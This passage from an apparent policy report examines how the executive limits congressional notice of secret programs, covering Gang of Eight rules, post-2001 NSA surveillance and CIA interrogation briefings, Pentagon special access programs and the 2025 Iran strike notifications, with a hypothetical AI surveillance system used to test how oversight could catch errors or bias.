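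No statute or committee rule provides for Gang of Four notification. An agency that uses it does not need a presidential determination, a written statement of reasons or a review after 180 days. Some critics call the practice unlawful for that reason. Officials defend it by citing the general duty to inform the committees, which allows for the protection of sensitive sources and methods. Before becoming director of national intelligence, James Clapper told senators that the law gave him some latitude over how, but not whether, to inform the committees. Before taking over the CIA, Leon Panetta promised to discuss with the committee leaders when to inform the other members.

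Committee leaders have sometimes decided whether to share what they were told. Bayh recalled that the President had told him about several matters but had not told the whole committee. He and the vice chairman, Barry Goldwater, kept some of them quiet and told the committee about others.

| Kind of notice | Who learns of the activity | When | What the executive must put in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
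| Normal notice of covert action | Both full committees | Before it starts | The finding |
| Gang of Eight | The eight; other committee members get a general description | Before it starts | The finding, and reasons at least every 180 days while the limit lasts |
| No prior notice of covert action | Both full committees | Afterward, "in a timely fashion" | The finding |
| Gang of Four | The four committee leaders | By custom, with no fixed deadline | Nothing specific to this kind of notice |

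An agency that wanted to tell as few legislators as possible about the example system would therefore probably notify the Gang of Four. It would have fewer people to tell and fewer conditions to meet than under the Gang of Eight rule, even though the system might run for years and affect far more people than a single covert action.

### The case for keeping the circle small

Supporters of the Gang of Eight say that it still protects the most sensitive operations while keeping Congress involved, as Congress intended. Even if the eight cannot share details with their colleagues, they can take their concerns straight to the President and use the appropriations process to withhold money until the executive changes course. In the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2009), the Obama White House described limited notice as part of a "fundamental compact" that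 balanced congressional oversight against the President's duty to protect secrets, and promised to use the procedure only in extraordinary circumstances.

This argument is strong for the hostage rescue, because surprise was essential, a leak could have killed people, and the need for secrecy would have mostly passed within days. It is weaker for a program that runs for years, because more officials learn of it over time and the full committees have to vote on its budget without knowing what it is.

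Critics reply that Presidents have overused the procedure and that the eight could not take notes or consult their lawyers. The public can't check the claim of overuse. The Congressional Research Service could not establish whether Presidents had used the procedure only in the kinds of cases Congress intended, or even whether they had always given reasons. Since 2010, the President has had to record which members received each finding and when. The evidence should therefore now exist, but the law does not require the President to publish it.

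### The attempt to give the committees control

The House had already passed an intelligence bill in 2008, under President George W. Bush, that required fuller briefings for all committee members, and the White House threatened to veto it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *House Approves 2009 Intelligence Bill Despite Veto Threat*, Hoekstra doubted that the bill deserved a veto, "unless the objection is to proper oversight." He was willing to defend the Gang of Eight, but he also wanted his committee to be better informed.

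In June 2009, with Democrats in control of both Congress and the White House, the House Intelligence Committee went further with a new bill that removed the President's power to limit notice to the eight. Each intelligence committee would instead write its own procedures and decide when only some members should hear about an action. The committee's chairman, Silvestre Reyes, later explained in the *Congressional Record* that members thought Presidents had overused the Gang of Eight, and that the whole committee should have known about matters of critical importance.

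The Obama administration threatened a veto on July 8. Its statement appealed to "a long tradition spanning decades of comity between the branches" and repeated the Bush White House's phrase from a year earlier about a fundamental compact, as the Federation of American Scientists' *White House Threatens Veto of Intelligence Bill* shows. The tradition was only 29 years old. The Federation pointed out that Congress had created it during one crisis and elaborated on it after another, so a further change would not have been surprising. The administration also objected that the bill would force it to disclose internal legal advice, which Presidents of both parties had kept confidential.

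House leaders then took the bill off the schedule, according to *Digest for H.R. 2701* (2010). The Senate's version left the Gang of Eight in place and only tightened the reporting rules. Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, indicated that he would recommend vetoing even this version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2010). In February 2010 the House voted 235 to 168 for a milder bill that kept the Gang of Eight but added conditions. House Republicans complained in *Legislative Bulletin* (2010) that the bill abandoned a bipartisan agreement and left it unclear whether all committee members would hear about sensitive matters. The White House renewed its veto threat in March.

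In September 2010, Speaker Nancy Pelosi reached a compromise with the Senate and the administration. The compromise added the 180-day review and the general description for members outside the eight. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, described it in the *Congressional Record*'s *Intelligence Authorization Act* (2010). She argued that limited notice existed to protect sensitive details, and that Congress had never meant it to hide whole programs from the full committees.

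The administration had threatened to veto an earlier bill that required a general description. It accepted this one because the description only had to be "consistent with the reasons for not yet fully informing" the other members. Robert Litt, the top lawyer for the director of national intelligence, wrote to Feinstein that the administration took this to allow whatever description the President considered appropriate. He also wrote that the duty to provide an action's legal basis required the administration to explain that basis but not to hand over privileged advice. Obama repeated both readings when he signed the bill, in the White House's *Statement by the President on the Intelligence Authorization Act*.

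Senator Christopher Bond, the committee's senior Republican, supported the deal. In the *Congressional Record*'s *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010* (2010), he called the final wording "somewhat weaker" than the Senate's original. He also said the 180-day rule should cause the executive branch no difficulty, because it often reviewed its limits on access anyway.

Congress gained a requirement that the President give written reasons for limiting notification and revisit them. The other committee members now at least know that something is being withheld from them and can press their leaders about it. But the House committee had wanted to decide who would be told, and the President kept that decision.

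### Changes since 2010

Congress has changed the rule little since then. In 2014 it required the President to prepare, for each type of covert activity, a written plan for responding to a leak about it. A 2019 amendment adjusted the margins of the text, and a 2023 amendment replaced "section" with "subsection."

The intelligence law of December 2025, part of the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), lists no section on notice of covert action. The summary of the next year's bill that the House Intelligence Committee (2026) published in July lists none either, and neither does the section-by-section account of the Senate bill in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Both bills cover AI at some length, but neither committee proposed to change who is notified of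 a covert action.

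## Surveillance and interrogation briefings after 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush began two secret programs and told only a few members of Congress about them. The NSA monitored international communications without court orders, and the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons and questioned them with methods that included waterboarding, which makes a person feel they are drowning. Both programs ran for years, so there is a long record of what the briefed members knew and what they could do about it.

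### Who heard about the surveillance

Bush signed the first order for the surveillance on October 4, 2001, and renewed it about every 45 days until it lapsed in February 2007. According to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) by the inspectors general of five agencies, the NSA could intercept calls and messages into and out of the United States if it had reason to believe that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. The orders also covered other activities that were still classified in 2009. These included collecting metadata in bulk (records of who contacted whom and when, without the content), according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *NSA IG Report*, a working draft that later became public.

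Congress first heard about the program three weeks after it began. By January 2007 the NSA had given about 49 briefings to members and their staff, but only 17 of them came before *The New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005. That is one briefing every three months before the leak and more than two a month afterward. The table lists some of the main briefings, mostly from a timeline compiled by the NSA Office of the Inspector General.

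| Date | Who received the briefing |
|---|---|
| October 25, 2001 | The four intelligence committee leaders |
| November 14, 2001 | The four committee leaders |
| Early December 2001 | The two leaders of the Senate's defense spending subcommittee |
| January 29, 2003 | The four committee leaders |
| July 17, 2003 | Senator Jay Rockefeller (his first, according to his staff) |
| March 10, 2004 | The full Gang of Eight |
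| May 17, 2006 | Both full intelligence committees |

On the day the full intelligence committees were first briefed on the NSA surveillance program, the administration declassified a list of 30 earlier briefings. The Lawrence Journal-World's *First congressional briefings on NSA surveillance given* reported that 31 members had attended at least one, and that no more than a dozen attended any one briefing. Fox News' *Intel Panels Hear From NSA Director* counted 95 visits, about three per member.

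Far more people inside the executive branch knew about the program. According to the NSA's draft report, more than 190 people had access after 30 days, more than 500 by June 2002 and 3,033 by January 2007. Only 60 of the 3,033, about 2 percent, worked in Congress. It was harder for overseers to get access than for analysts. A program manager could approve access for operational staff at the NSA, the CIA and the FBI, but Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, needed the White House's permission to tell a legislator, a judge or even his own inspector general, who had to wait until August 2002. The *2009 Joint IG Report on the PSP Annex Vol. II* (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009) records that the inspector general for the director of national intelligence got access only in 2008, after the program had ended.

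### Rockefeller's letter and the rules for briefings

Rockefeller became the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003. His staff told UPI (2005) that he first heard about the surveillance in July 2003. The NSA's timeline lists a January briefing for the committee's senior Democrat but does not name the attendees.

On the day of the July briefing, Rockefeller sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. The program reminded him of a data-mining project that the Senate was trying to defund, according to emptywheel's *Jay Rockefeller's Surveillance Machines* (2010), a post on a national security blog. Rockefeller wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer. Because he could not consult staff or counsel on his own, he felt "unable to fully evaluate much less endorse these activities." He kept a copy of the letter. The journalist James Risen, in a passage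 quoted by EFF, found no evidence that Cheney replied.

Other members described the same restrictions. In January 2006 Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained to Bush that members at such briefings could not take notes, ask their lawyers for advice or discuss the issues with committee colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, who later chaired that committee, said he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to restricted briefings. In an interview cited by the Congressional Research Service, he said "we were at a huge disadvantage" because the administration and the intelligence agencies "called the shots."

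Bush's orders let the NSA "acquire" certain internet metadata. The agency's leaders and lawyers decided that it did not acquire a record until an analyst selected it, so it could gather records in bulk and select from them later. If a briefer had told Rockefeller that the NSA acquired only records linked to terrorism, he would have needed a lawyer to ask what "acquire" meant and an engineer to ask what happened to the other records. Without notes, he could not have checked the exact wording afterward.

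### What two more lawyers found

Events inside the Justice Department show how much expert advice could matter. Until May 2003, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the department's legal advice office with access to the program, and he wrote the memos justifying it without his supervisor's knowledge. Attorney General John Ashcroft asked the White House to give his deputy and chief of staff access, but it did not approve the request.

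After Yoo left, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith gained access to the program and found serious problems with his work. Yoo had argued that Congress never meant its surveillance law to apply in wartime, but he had not mentioned the law's provision allowing 15 days of warrantless surveillance after a declaration of war. He had also described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately. Ashcroft had been certifying the President's orders as lawful since 2001, but in May 2004 he wrote that he had misunderstood some of what he was certifying until Philbin and Goldsmith explained the program to him.

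In March 2004, James Comey, who was standing in for Ashcroft while Ashcroft was ill, refused to approve the program's next renewal. Bush renewed it anyway. Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign, and Bush then ended some activities, including the bulk collection of internet metadata. The change was partly procedural, because in July the court that handles secret surveillance orders gave the NSA essentially the same authority, with limits on which data links it could use and how many people could see the data.

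The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the White House's limits on access had undermined the department's legal review. A senator who received only occasional spoken briefings had little chance of understanding a program that the Attorney General could misunderstand even while certifying it every few weeks.

The dispute also led to the only briefing of the full Gang of Eight before the press reports. White House and intelligence officials met the eight on March 10, 2004, to tell them about the impasse, but invited no one from the Justice Department. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, wrote in his notes that the members agreed the program should continue. Pelosi, Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, the Senate minority leader, later denied that there was any such consensus. The inspectors general did not interview the congressional leaders, so their report does not settle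 who was right.

Hayden decided to keep the program running without the Attorney General's signature. According to the NSA's draft report, he gave three reasons: the program was valuable, the agency's lawyers thought it legal, and the members of Congress he had briefed the day before had supported it. Members who could not get legal advice had thus helped to reassure the NSA while the Justice Department was withholding its approval.

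### What the CIA told Congress about interrogation

The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report on the CIA's detention and interrogation program found that the agency had kept most of the committee uninformed for four years. The CIA first briefed the committee's leaders on its harsh interrogation methods in September 2002, after it had used them on the prisoner Abu Zubaydah. Senator Bob Graham, then the chairman, asked for more information but did not get it. CIA staff noted among themselves that he would soon leave the committee. The other members received no briefing on the methods until September 6, 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the program. By then, 117 of the 119 known prisoners had entered CIA custody.

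The report also found that the CIA gave the committee's leaders inaccurate information, and that its briefings were still inaccurate once they included the full committee. The CIA admitted some mistakes but denied intending to mislead Congress. The committee's Republican minority rejected much of the report.

The briefed members disagreed about what they had heard. According to a list of briefings that the CIA sent to Congress in 2009, Pelosi and Porter Goss, who then led the House committee, learned in September 2002 which methods the agency had used on Abu Zubaydah. Pelosi said the briefers had told them that waterboarding was not in use. Goss said they had understood what the CIA was doing. The CIA also told Graham that it had briefed him on four dates, but he checked his detailed notebooks and found that three of those briefings had not happened. The agency conceded that he was right.

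### Whether limited notice was lawful

The Gang of Eight rule covers covert action but not intelligence collection. *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence* (Cumming, 2006), a Congressional Research Service memo, concluded that the surveillance looked like intelligence collection. If it was, the President had to keep both intelligence committees fully informed, and telling only the Gang of Eight appeared inconsistent with the law.

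The administration had two main replies. First, it argued that agencies must protect sensitive sources and methods when they inform the committees. Cumming accepted this but noted that Congress had spoken of holding back "certain sensitive aspects" of a program, and had never recognized a right to hide the program's existence. The administration could answer that discussing this program at all would expose its methods. Second, it argued that committee leaders had accepted limited briefings for years. The Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration* records the administration's claim that such briefings were "common practice." That is true, but the leaders' acceptance of the practice could not change a statute.

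The administration also said it had briefed the Gang of Eight more than twelve times. Senator Arlen Specter, a Republican, pointed out that nearly all these briefings had gone only to the intelligence committee leaders. In Specter's view, the administration had broken the law at every briefing except the one on March 10, 2004, according to emptywheel's *FISA and the Warrantless Wiretap Briefings* (2008). In 2006, as chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Specter wrote to Cheney that the administration's position "denigrates the constitutional authority and responsibility of the Congress."

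It is less clear whether the interrogation program was a covert action. Dennis Blair, soon to be director of national intelligence, told senators in 2009 that neither program had been one, so neither qualified for Gang of Eight briefings. Hayden, who had by then run both the NSA and the CIA, said a few months later that the interrogation program "began life as a covert action." The Federation of American Scientists pointed out the contradiction and noted that Blair had not yet seen the classified files. Hayden was better placed to know, and if he was right, the President could limit notice of that program, but this would not excuse inaccurate briefings.

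For the surveillance, Cumming's reading is the stronger one.

### How the surveillance became public

*The New York Times* published its story on December 16, 2005, and attributed it to nearly a dozen current and former officials. Bush confirmed the interceptions the next day. Thomas Tamm, a lawyer in the Justice Department office that applied for surveillance warrants, told *Newsweek* in 2008 that he had contacted the newspaper. In 2007, FBI agents searched the home of Diane Roark, a former House Intelligence Committee staffer, who denied being a source. Prosecutors never charged anyone with giving the story to the *Times*, and no public finding has identified a briefed legislator as a source.

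The secret lasted for just over four years. Nobody can say whether it would have lasted as long if the full committees had known, but more than 500 people already had access in June 2002, including about six members of Congress. The two committees together had about 40 members, so telling the rest would have made the group about 7 percent larger. The added risk would have been small unless legislators leak far more often than officials.

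Tamm's account also suggests how narrow access can backfire. His office handled cases that drew on the surveillance, but few of its lawyers had access to the program. Lawyers who notice something odd in their cases and can't get an explanation may suspect the worst.

### What the briefed members could have done

Rockefeller released his letter three days after the *Times* story, and Republicans attacked him for it. Pat Roberts, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told The Washington Times (2005) that senators have significant tools for influencing the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools." Cheney later called the objection a "CYA," slang for protecting oneself from blame (The Hill, *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'*). Hayden told the inspectors general that nobody at his many briefings had suggested stopping the program.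 He said he had done more than "flip through slides" and had stayed as long as members had questions.

The critics had a point, since Rockefeller could have written again or demanded a meeting with Bush. He might also have told his committee, because the ban on sharing came from the executive branch and not from any clear statute. But defying the ban would have carried a legal risk, and he could not ask a lawyer how large it was.

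Cutting the program's funds would also have been difficult. The NSA spent about $146 million on it from 2002 to 2006, out of extra money Congress had provided for counterterrorism. Two senators on the defense spending subcommittee knew about the program from December 2001. To cut its funding openly, they would have had to persuade colleagues to vote against it without being able to describe it.

Harman's experience with the CIA shows how little a private objection could achieve. In February 2003 she wrote to the agency's top lawyer about the interrogation methods and urged the CIA not to destroy its videotapes of Abu Zubaydah, but the agency destroyed them in 2005.

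### Which problems came from the size of the group

Some of the failures came from telling too few people. Most members of the intelligence committees oversaw the NSA for more than four years without knowing about one of its most disputed programs, so they could not object to it, vote on it or ask for a legal opinion. Better briefing conditions for the four leaders would not have let the other members do any of these things.

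Rockefeller knew that the program existed and suspected that something was wrong, but complained that he could not test that suspicion. Another 30 members under the same rules would have had the same trouble, although a larger group might have included someone with the right background or willing to break the rules. The ban on notes was also the main cause of the arguments over who said what in 2002 and 2004. The inspectors general could quote Gonzales's notes of the March 2004 meeting, but the members had no notes of their own.

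Relaxing these conditions would have added little risk of leaks. Giving access to one lawyer and one technical specialist for each committee would have added four people to the more than 500 who had access in June 2002, an increase of less than 1 percent. Members could have kept notes in the committees' secure rooms, which would have added some risk, but far less than the NSA's own files did.

Neither a larger group nor better conditions would guarantee honest briefings. If the Senate report is right, the CIA misinformed the full committee as well as its leaders. A lawyer who hears only what the agency chooses to say can catch a weak argument but may miss a false statement. Someone has to compare the briefing with the agency's records to catch false statements.

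### The example system under the same rules

Suppose the four committee leaders receive a spoken briefing on the example system, which recommended 2,000 people for surveillance last year, including the 12 opposition politicians. The briefer describes five successful cases. If the agency picked the five at random, the chance that any of them involved one of the 12 politicians would be only about 3 percent. The chance would be even lower if the agency chose cases to make a good impression.

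Ordinary errors would be just as hard to find. In 2005, the NSA's inspector general compared the domestic phone numbers and internet addresses that officials had approved for surveillance with those that the agency was collecting. The agency was still collecting some that it should have dropped, had missed others that it should have added, and was collecting some because of typing errors. These errors would not have been visible in a briefing or in the list of approved targets alone.

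A biased AI system would be harder still to detect. If the example system recommended surveillance twice as often for people who attend a mosque as for people who don't, given equally strong evidence, each recommendation might still look reasonable by itself. One specialist with access to the whole log could find the bias by comparing hundreds of matched cases, which forty legislators could not do at a spoken briefing.

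## Special access programs and Congress's own secrecy rules

David Addington, Vice President Cheney's counsel, could personally decide who in the administration learned about the NSA's surveillance after 2001, according to WBUR (2009). The Pentagon has standing rules on who can learn about its special access programs, which are classified programs with stricter access controls than their classification level alone would require. If the Pentagon ran the example system, it could well make the system a special access program, and these rules would then determine which engineers, contractors and legislators knew about it.

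### How a program limits who knows

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) allows officials to use special access controls when a secret faces an exceptional threat and the normal rules are not enough to protect it, or when a statute requires the controls.

According to the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), a person can join a special access program only if someone already in it nominates them and explains why the work requires access. The nominee normally needs a Secret or Top Secret clearance, enrollment in continuous vetting and a recent security questionnaire, and an approving official then decides. A security officer explains what the program protects only after the nominee signs a nondisclosure agreement. Participants can face random polygraph tests, and the Pentagon immediately suspends the access of anyone who refuses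 one. People who leave get a debriefing, but the agreement still binds them.

Participants in special access programs work in accredited rooms and on networks built for the programs' material. A central Pentagon office keeps a database of everyone admitted and every accredited room. The database is useful after a leak because agencies' reports to investigators often lack such a list.

Many programs sit inside a broader "umbrella" made up of compartments, which can contain sub-compartments. Under the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), anyone admitted to an umbrella can normally see everything beneath it. Counting only the people admitted directly to a sub-compartment would therefore miss some of those who know its secret.

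### Who in Congress hears about each kind

The Pentagon admits that an acknowledged program exists but keeps its details secret. Officials may not confirm to outsiders that an unacknowledged program exists. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of Timber Wind, a project to develop a nuclear-powered rocket that was unacknowledged until it became public. A waived program is an unacknowledged program that the Secretary of Defense has exempted from normal reporting to Congress.

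Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code applies the same rules to acknowledged and unacknowledged programs. It calls for an annual report to the armed services and appropriations committees on each program's budget, milestones and costs. In a second annual report, the Secretary must justify the extra secrecy for each new program and identify existing programs with similar technology or a similar mission, which helps Congress spot duplication. No program may start until 30 days after the committees are notified. An editorial note in the Code lists both annual reports as ending in December 2021 under a law passed in 2016. The 30-day rule remains, and the Pentagon's 2024 instruction still directs officials to help prepare reports for Congress.

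Under the instruction, all members of the defense committees may see every program within their committee's jurisdiction except the waived ones. Members of the intelligence committees may see only the programs that the Pentagon designates as intelligence-related. The two armed services committees alone have more than 80 members, about twice as many as the two intelligence committees. The Pentagon therefore gives far more legislators access to programs it won't publicly acknowledge than Presidents would have had to tell about the NSA's surveillance.

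For a waived program, the Secretary must find that putting the information in a normal report would harm national security. The information then goes only to the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee. That makes eight legislators across the four full committees. The law also counts the two defense spending subcommittees, which could raise the number to 12 if different people lead them.

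| | Gang of Eight | Waived program |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators told | Eight | Eight to 12 |
| Who they are | Party leaders and intelligence committee leaders | Leaders of the armed services and appropriations committees |
| Who limits notice | The President | The Secretary of Defense |
| Trigger | Extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests | A normal report would harm national security |
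| Review | Written reasons every 180 days | No deadline in section 119; the Pentagon reviews its programs yearly |
| Other committee members | A general description | No description required |

Almost any special access program would meet the test for a waiver if the Secretary thought the committees might leak. But the Secretary must decide case by case and justify each waiver to the committee leaders.

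The statute also leaves unclear how a waiver fits with the 30-day rule. The Secretary may waive requirements about what reports contain, but not the separate duty to notify the committees before a program starts. On a strict reading, every committee member should learn that a waived program is coming. The Pentagon could reply that telling a committee's leaders counts as telling the committee.

The leaders who hear about waived programs have some advantages over the Gang of Eight. They help write the defense budget, so they can try to cut a program's money within their own committees. Some of their staff also have access. The U.S. Air Force's *AFPD16-7* (2017) gave the committees' staff directors access to waived programs, and the Pentagon's 2024 instruction adds one security manager per committee. If each of the four full committees has a staff director from each party, the group includes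 20 people, eight leaders and 12 staff. A senator in Rockefeller's position could discuss the program with a staff director, though probably not with an engineer. Intelligence committee leaders and their staff join the group when a waived program falls within their jurisdiction.

Congress also requires similar reports on programs that the Pentagon restricts by other means, to keep the executive from avoiding these rules by using a different label. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119a*, if the defense committees had access to a classified program when the defense law for fiscal year 2022 took effect, neither the secretary of defense nor the director of national intelligence may cut off that access.

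A 2022 law, the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, covers secret programs in parts of the government that had no such reporting rules, including programs created at the President's direction. The agency must notify the four party leaders 30 days before the program starts and brief them before spending any money on it. The four leaders are an even smaller group than the Gang of Eight, and none of them has to sit on a committee with expertise in the subject.

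### What Congress requires of its own members and staff

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, although the Pentagon's instruction, read literally, holds them to the same entry requirements as everyone else, including a clearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains that the Constitution sets the qualifications for their office and that only an amendment could add another. Air Force guidance from 2012, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, treated members as cleared automatically once elected. In 2021 the Pentagon also stopped requiring members of Congress, some committee staff and senior political appointees to complete its five-question screening form, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Removes Screening Questionnaire on Special Access Program* (2021).

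The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) sets out Congress's rules as of May 2026. Once in each two-year Congress, every House member must swear not to disclose classified information except as the House allows. Senators take no secrecy oath, but Senate staff with clearances must sign nondisclosure agreements.

Both chambers let each member have two personal staff with clearances. Senators on certain committees, including Armed Services, can have a third, and a party leader can waive the limit for any senator. The House is stricter about sensitive compartmented information, the category that covers intelligence sources and methods. It bars members' personal staff from access, including aides who also work for a committee.

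The Pentagon bars the personal staff of senators and representatives from special access programs. A representative who learns about such a program through her seat on the Armed Services Committee therefore cannot discuss it with her own aides. She can turn to the few committee staff with access, but they work for the committee and its leaders. *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, published by the watchdog group POGO, argues that such gaps weaken oversight because members rely on staff to read and explain large amounts of material.

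The Senate's security office or the House Sergeant at Arms investigates congressional employees who may have mishandled secrets. Employees can face anything from a reprimand to dismissal. If the Senate's security office thinks an employee broke the rules deliberately, it can refer the case to the Justice Department. The ethics committees can investigate members over leaks of intelligence information.

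Some legislators have wanted stricter rules. In 2006 Representative Steve Buyer proposed security clearances for members of the House Intelligence Committee and the defense spending subcommittee. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearances Proposed for Some House Members*, he cited Randy Cunningham, who had served on both panels and had recently been convicted of taking bribes. Supporters of such plans argued that vetting would exclude untrustworthy members, make the rest more careful, and perhaps persuade agencies to share more. But a 2011 version of the Congressional Research Service report also included the objection that Congress would lose independence if the executive did the vetting, which could let an agency help decide who oversees it.

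The less clearances prevent leaks, the stronger the objection seems, and Snowden and Teixeira both had clearances. Training raises fewer constitutional problems. In April 2026 Representative Pat Fallon introduced a resolution to require counterintelligence and secrecy training for House members and staff with classified access. Those who did not complete it would lose that access, according to congress.wiki, a site that summarizes legislation.

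### What compartments have cost

GAO's *Special Access Programs*, a 1988 review by Congress's audit office, found that the Pentagon, citing security, kept no complete list of its special access programs and that no central office knew about all of them. Without a list, nobody could reliably check whether two programs were paying for the same work. Officials had also created programs without showing that normal security would fail.

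The next year, GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1989) found that more organizations were reviewing these programs, but some had trouble getting access in time. The Air Force and Navy were still not meeting all of the Pentagon's own reporting requirements. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) found that the Pentagon monitored secret acquisition programs less well than others, particularly those with weak contracting controls and poor records. The Pentagon also disguised the secret programs' funding in unclassified budget documents. Oversight had increased by then, after Congress had complained for years that the Pentagon was withholding information.

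These findings are more than 30 years old, and the Pentagon's current rules address several of them. A central office now keeps the access database, senior officials must prevent programs from overlapping, and the department reviews every year whether each program still needs extra protection. The rules do not show whether those reviews are done well.

The Pentagon is moving toward less outside review of contractors' security. The 1989 audit noted that the Air Force and Navy were exempting more contracts from security inspections by the Defense Investigative Service. By July 2029, that agency's successor will no longer oversee contractors' security on any special access program, and the military services and other parts of the Pentagon will choose their own offices to do it. That may reduce the number of people who know about each program, but the inspectors will be less independent of the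 people they inspect.

The NSA's surveillance program is a clearer example of access limits hiding a legal mistake. emptywheel's *Working Thread NSA IG Report* (2013) describes how the agency's top lawyer asked for the Justice Department memo that justified the surveillance. Cheney's counsel refused, but read him a few paragraphs over a secure phone. When the NSA's inspector general and the top lawyer's deputy asked to see the memo in December 2003, the counsel refused again and said any request had to come from Hayden himself.

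The inspector general had been on the access list for more than a year by then, so letting him read the memo would not have revealed the program to anyone new, though it might have exposed Yoo's errors to someone outside the Justice Department. Using compartments to keep the memo from him added very little secrecy and removed a useful check.

Compartments have also kept large secrets for a long time. The Air Force first flew the F-117 stealth aircraft in June 1981 and did not acknowledge it until November 1988. The design stayed secret much better than the aircraft's existence did. Before the Air Force's acknowledgment, reporters had written about a stealth fighter and a toy company had sold a model of it, but the model was the wrong shape.

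A compartment that hides a design from a foreign air force is easier to justify than one that hides a legal argument from the agency's own lawyers. The example system would have both kinds of secret. Its data sources and technical weaknesses would need protection from adversaries, but its recommendations would affect so many people that outsiders would need to read the legal basis for them.

### The example system's access list

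Suppose the Pentagon ran the example system as a special access program, and the 2,000 people who knew about it included the vendor's staff. The invented numbers below show one plausible breakdown of that group.

| Group | People | What they could read |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 1,500 | Their own requests and the answers |
| Managers, lawyers and reviewers | 200 | The cases sent to them |
| Engineers, including 60 from the vendor | 180 | Parts of the log, when something breaks |
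| Log and network administrators | 60 | The whole log |
| Security officers | 60 | Records of who has access |

Most of the vendor's employees would not be on the list. The people who trained the underlying model do not need to know how the Pentagon uses it. The engineers who install and repair it on the classified network probably do. The rules let contractors see only the material their contract covers.

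Administrators may be the easiest group to forget, since they neither use the system nor decide its purpose. Snowden had worked as a systems administrator, and he took the NSA's draft history of its surveillance program despite that program's strict access list. The Pentagon's manual helps by requiring programs with a quota of places to count security and computer support staff toward it. Overseers could ask how many people can read the whole log and how many of them work for the vendor. Those two numbers would reveal very little about the targets.

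If the Secretary waived normal reporting, about 20 people in Congress would know about the system, or 1 percent of the 2,000. But if all 20 could read the whole log, the number of people with that access would rise by a third, from 60 administrators to 80 people. At Grimes's highest estimated leak rate, the chance that one of them would leak within a year would rise from about 1.5 to 1.9 percent. Most of the 20 would have no use for raw logs.

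Compartments also make it harder to check an AI system that combines sources. In the shipping clerk's case, the intercepted call and the informant's report might belong to two programs with separate access lists. Only someone on both lists would be allowed to read the complete log entry. As the system drew on more programs, fewer people could check its reasoning from start to finish, even though the system could read everything.

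In Congress, defense committee members have no automatic access to CIA programs, and intelligence committee members can see only some of the Pentagon's. If an AI system drew on programs from both the CIA and the Pentagon, each committee might be able to check part of a recommendation, but nobody could check all of it. A full check would require giving one group of overseers access to every program that feeds the system.

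That group could be small. The Pentagon can already admit GAO staff to special access programs for specific projects, usually after consulting the defense committees' leaders. Five auditors with access to the whole log would equal about 8 percent of the number of administrators who can already read it. Unlike the committee leaders, the auditors could spend months reading it.

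## Withheld notice: Iran in 2025 and Venezuela in 2026

Limited notification allows some oversight only if the executive notifies the few legislators on the list. In June 2025, the Trump administration bombed Iran's nuclear sites after telling some members of the Gang of Eight, mostly Republicans. In January 2026, it sent troops to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without telling any of them. Officials cited leaks in both cases, but with Iran they did so after the strikes, to justify sending Congress less material about the results.

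### Who heard about the Iran strikes

House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader John Thune, both Republicans, knew about the strikes in advance, according to Ferris and Rimmer in *Trump administration briefed top Republicans before Iran strikes, but not some Democrats*. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer got a call just under an hour before the strikes began. The caller told him military action was imminent but did not name the country. Officials tried several times to reach House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries but got through only afterward.

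Axios' *Jeffries fumes at Trump for blindsiding Congress on Iran strikes* (2025) reported that the administration also briefed the Republican chairs of the two intelligence committees beforehand, but not the committees' senior Democrats, Mark Warner and Jim Himes. Connecticut Public (2025) reported that Himes said he learned about the strikes on Twitter. So all four Republicans in the Gang of Eight knew beforehand, but only one of the four Democrats had any notice, and he didn't know which country was the target.

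Johnson argued that the danger was too urgent to wait for Congress to act. Urgency might excuse skipping a vote, but a phone call takes minutes, and officials had found time to call the Republican chairs. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, argued that the White House was "not obligated to call anyone" because the President was using his constitutional powers, and she described the calls as a courtesy.

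The Gang of Eight is supposed to include people with a reason to object. Without the Democrats, it consists mostly of the President's allies. A few Republicans did object, including Representatives Thomas Massie and Warren Davidson, who questioned whether the strikes were constitutional, but neither belonged to the Gang of Eight.

### The leaked assessment and CAPNET

Late on the Monday after the strikes, officials posted an early damage assessment to CAPNET, a system that the executive uses to share classified information with Congress. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, had written the assessment. CNN and then *The New York Times* reported parts of it the next afternoon. According to Fortune (2025), the agency had found that Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were largely intact, and that at least some highly enriched uranium had left the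 sites before the strikes. President Trump had said the sites were "obliterated," and the White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong."

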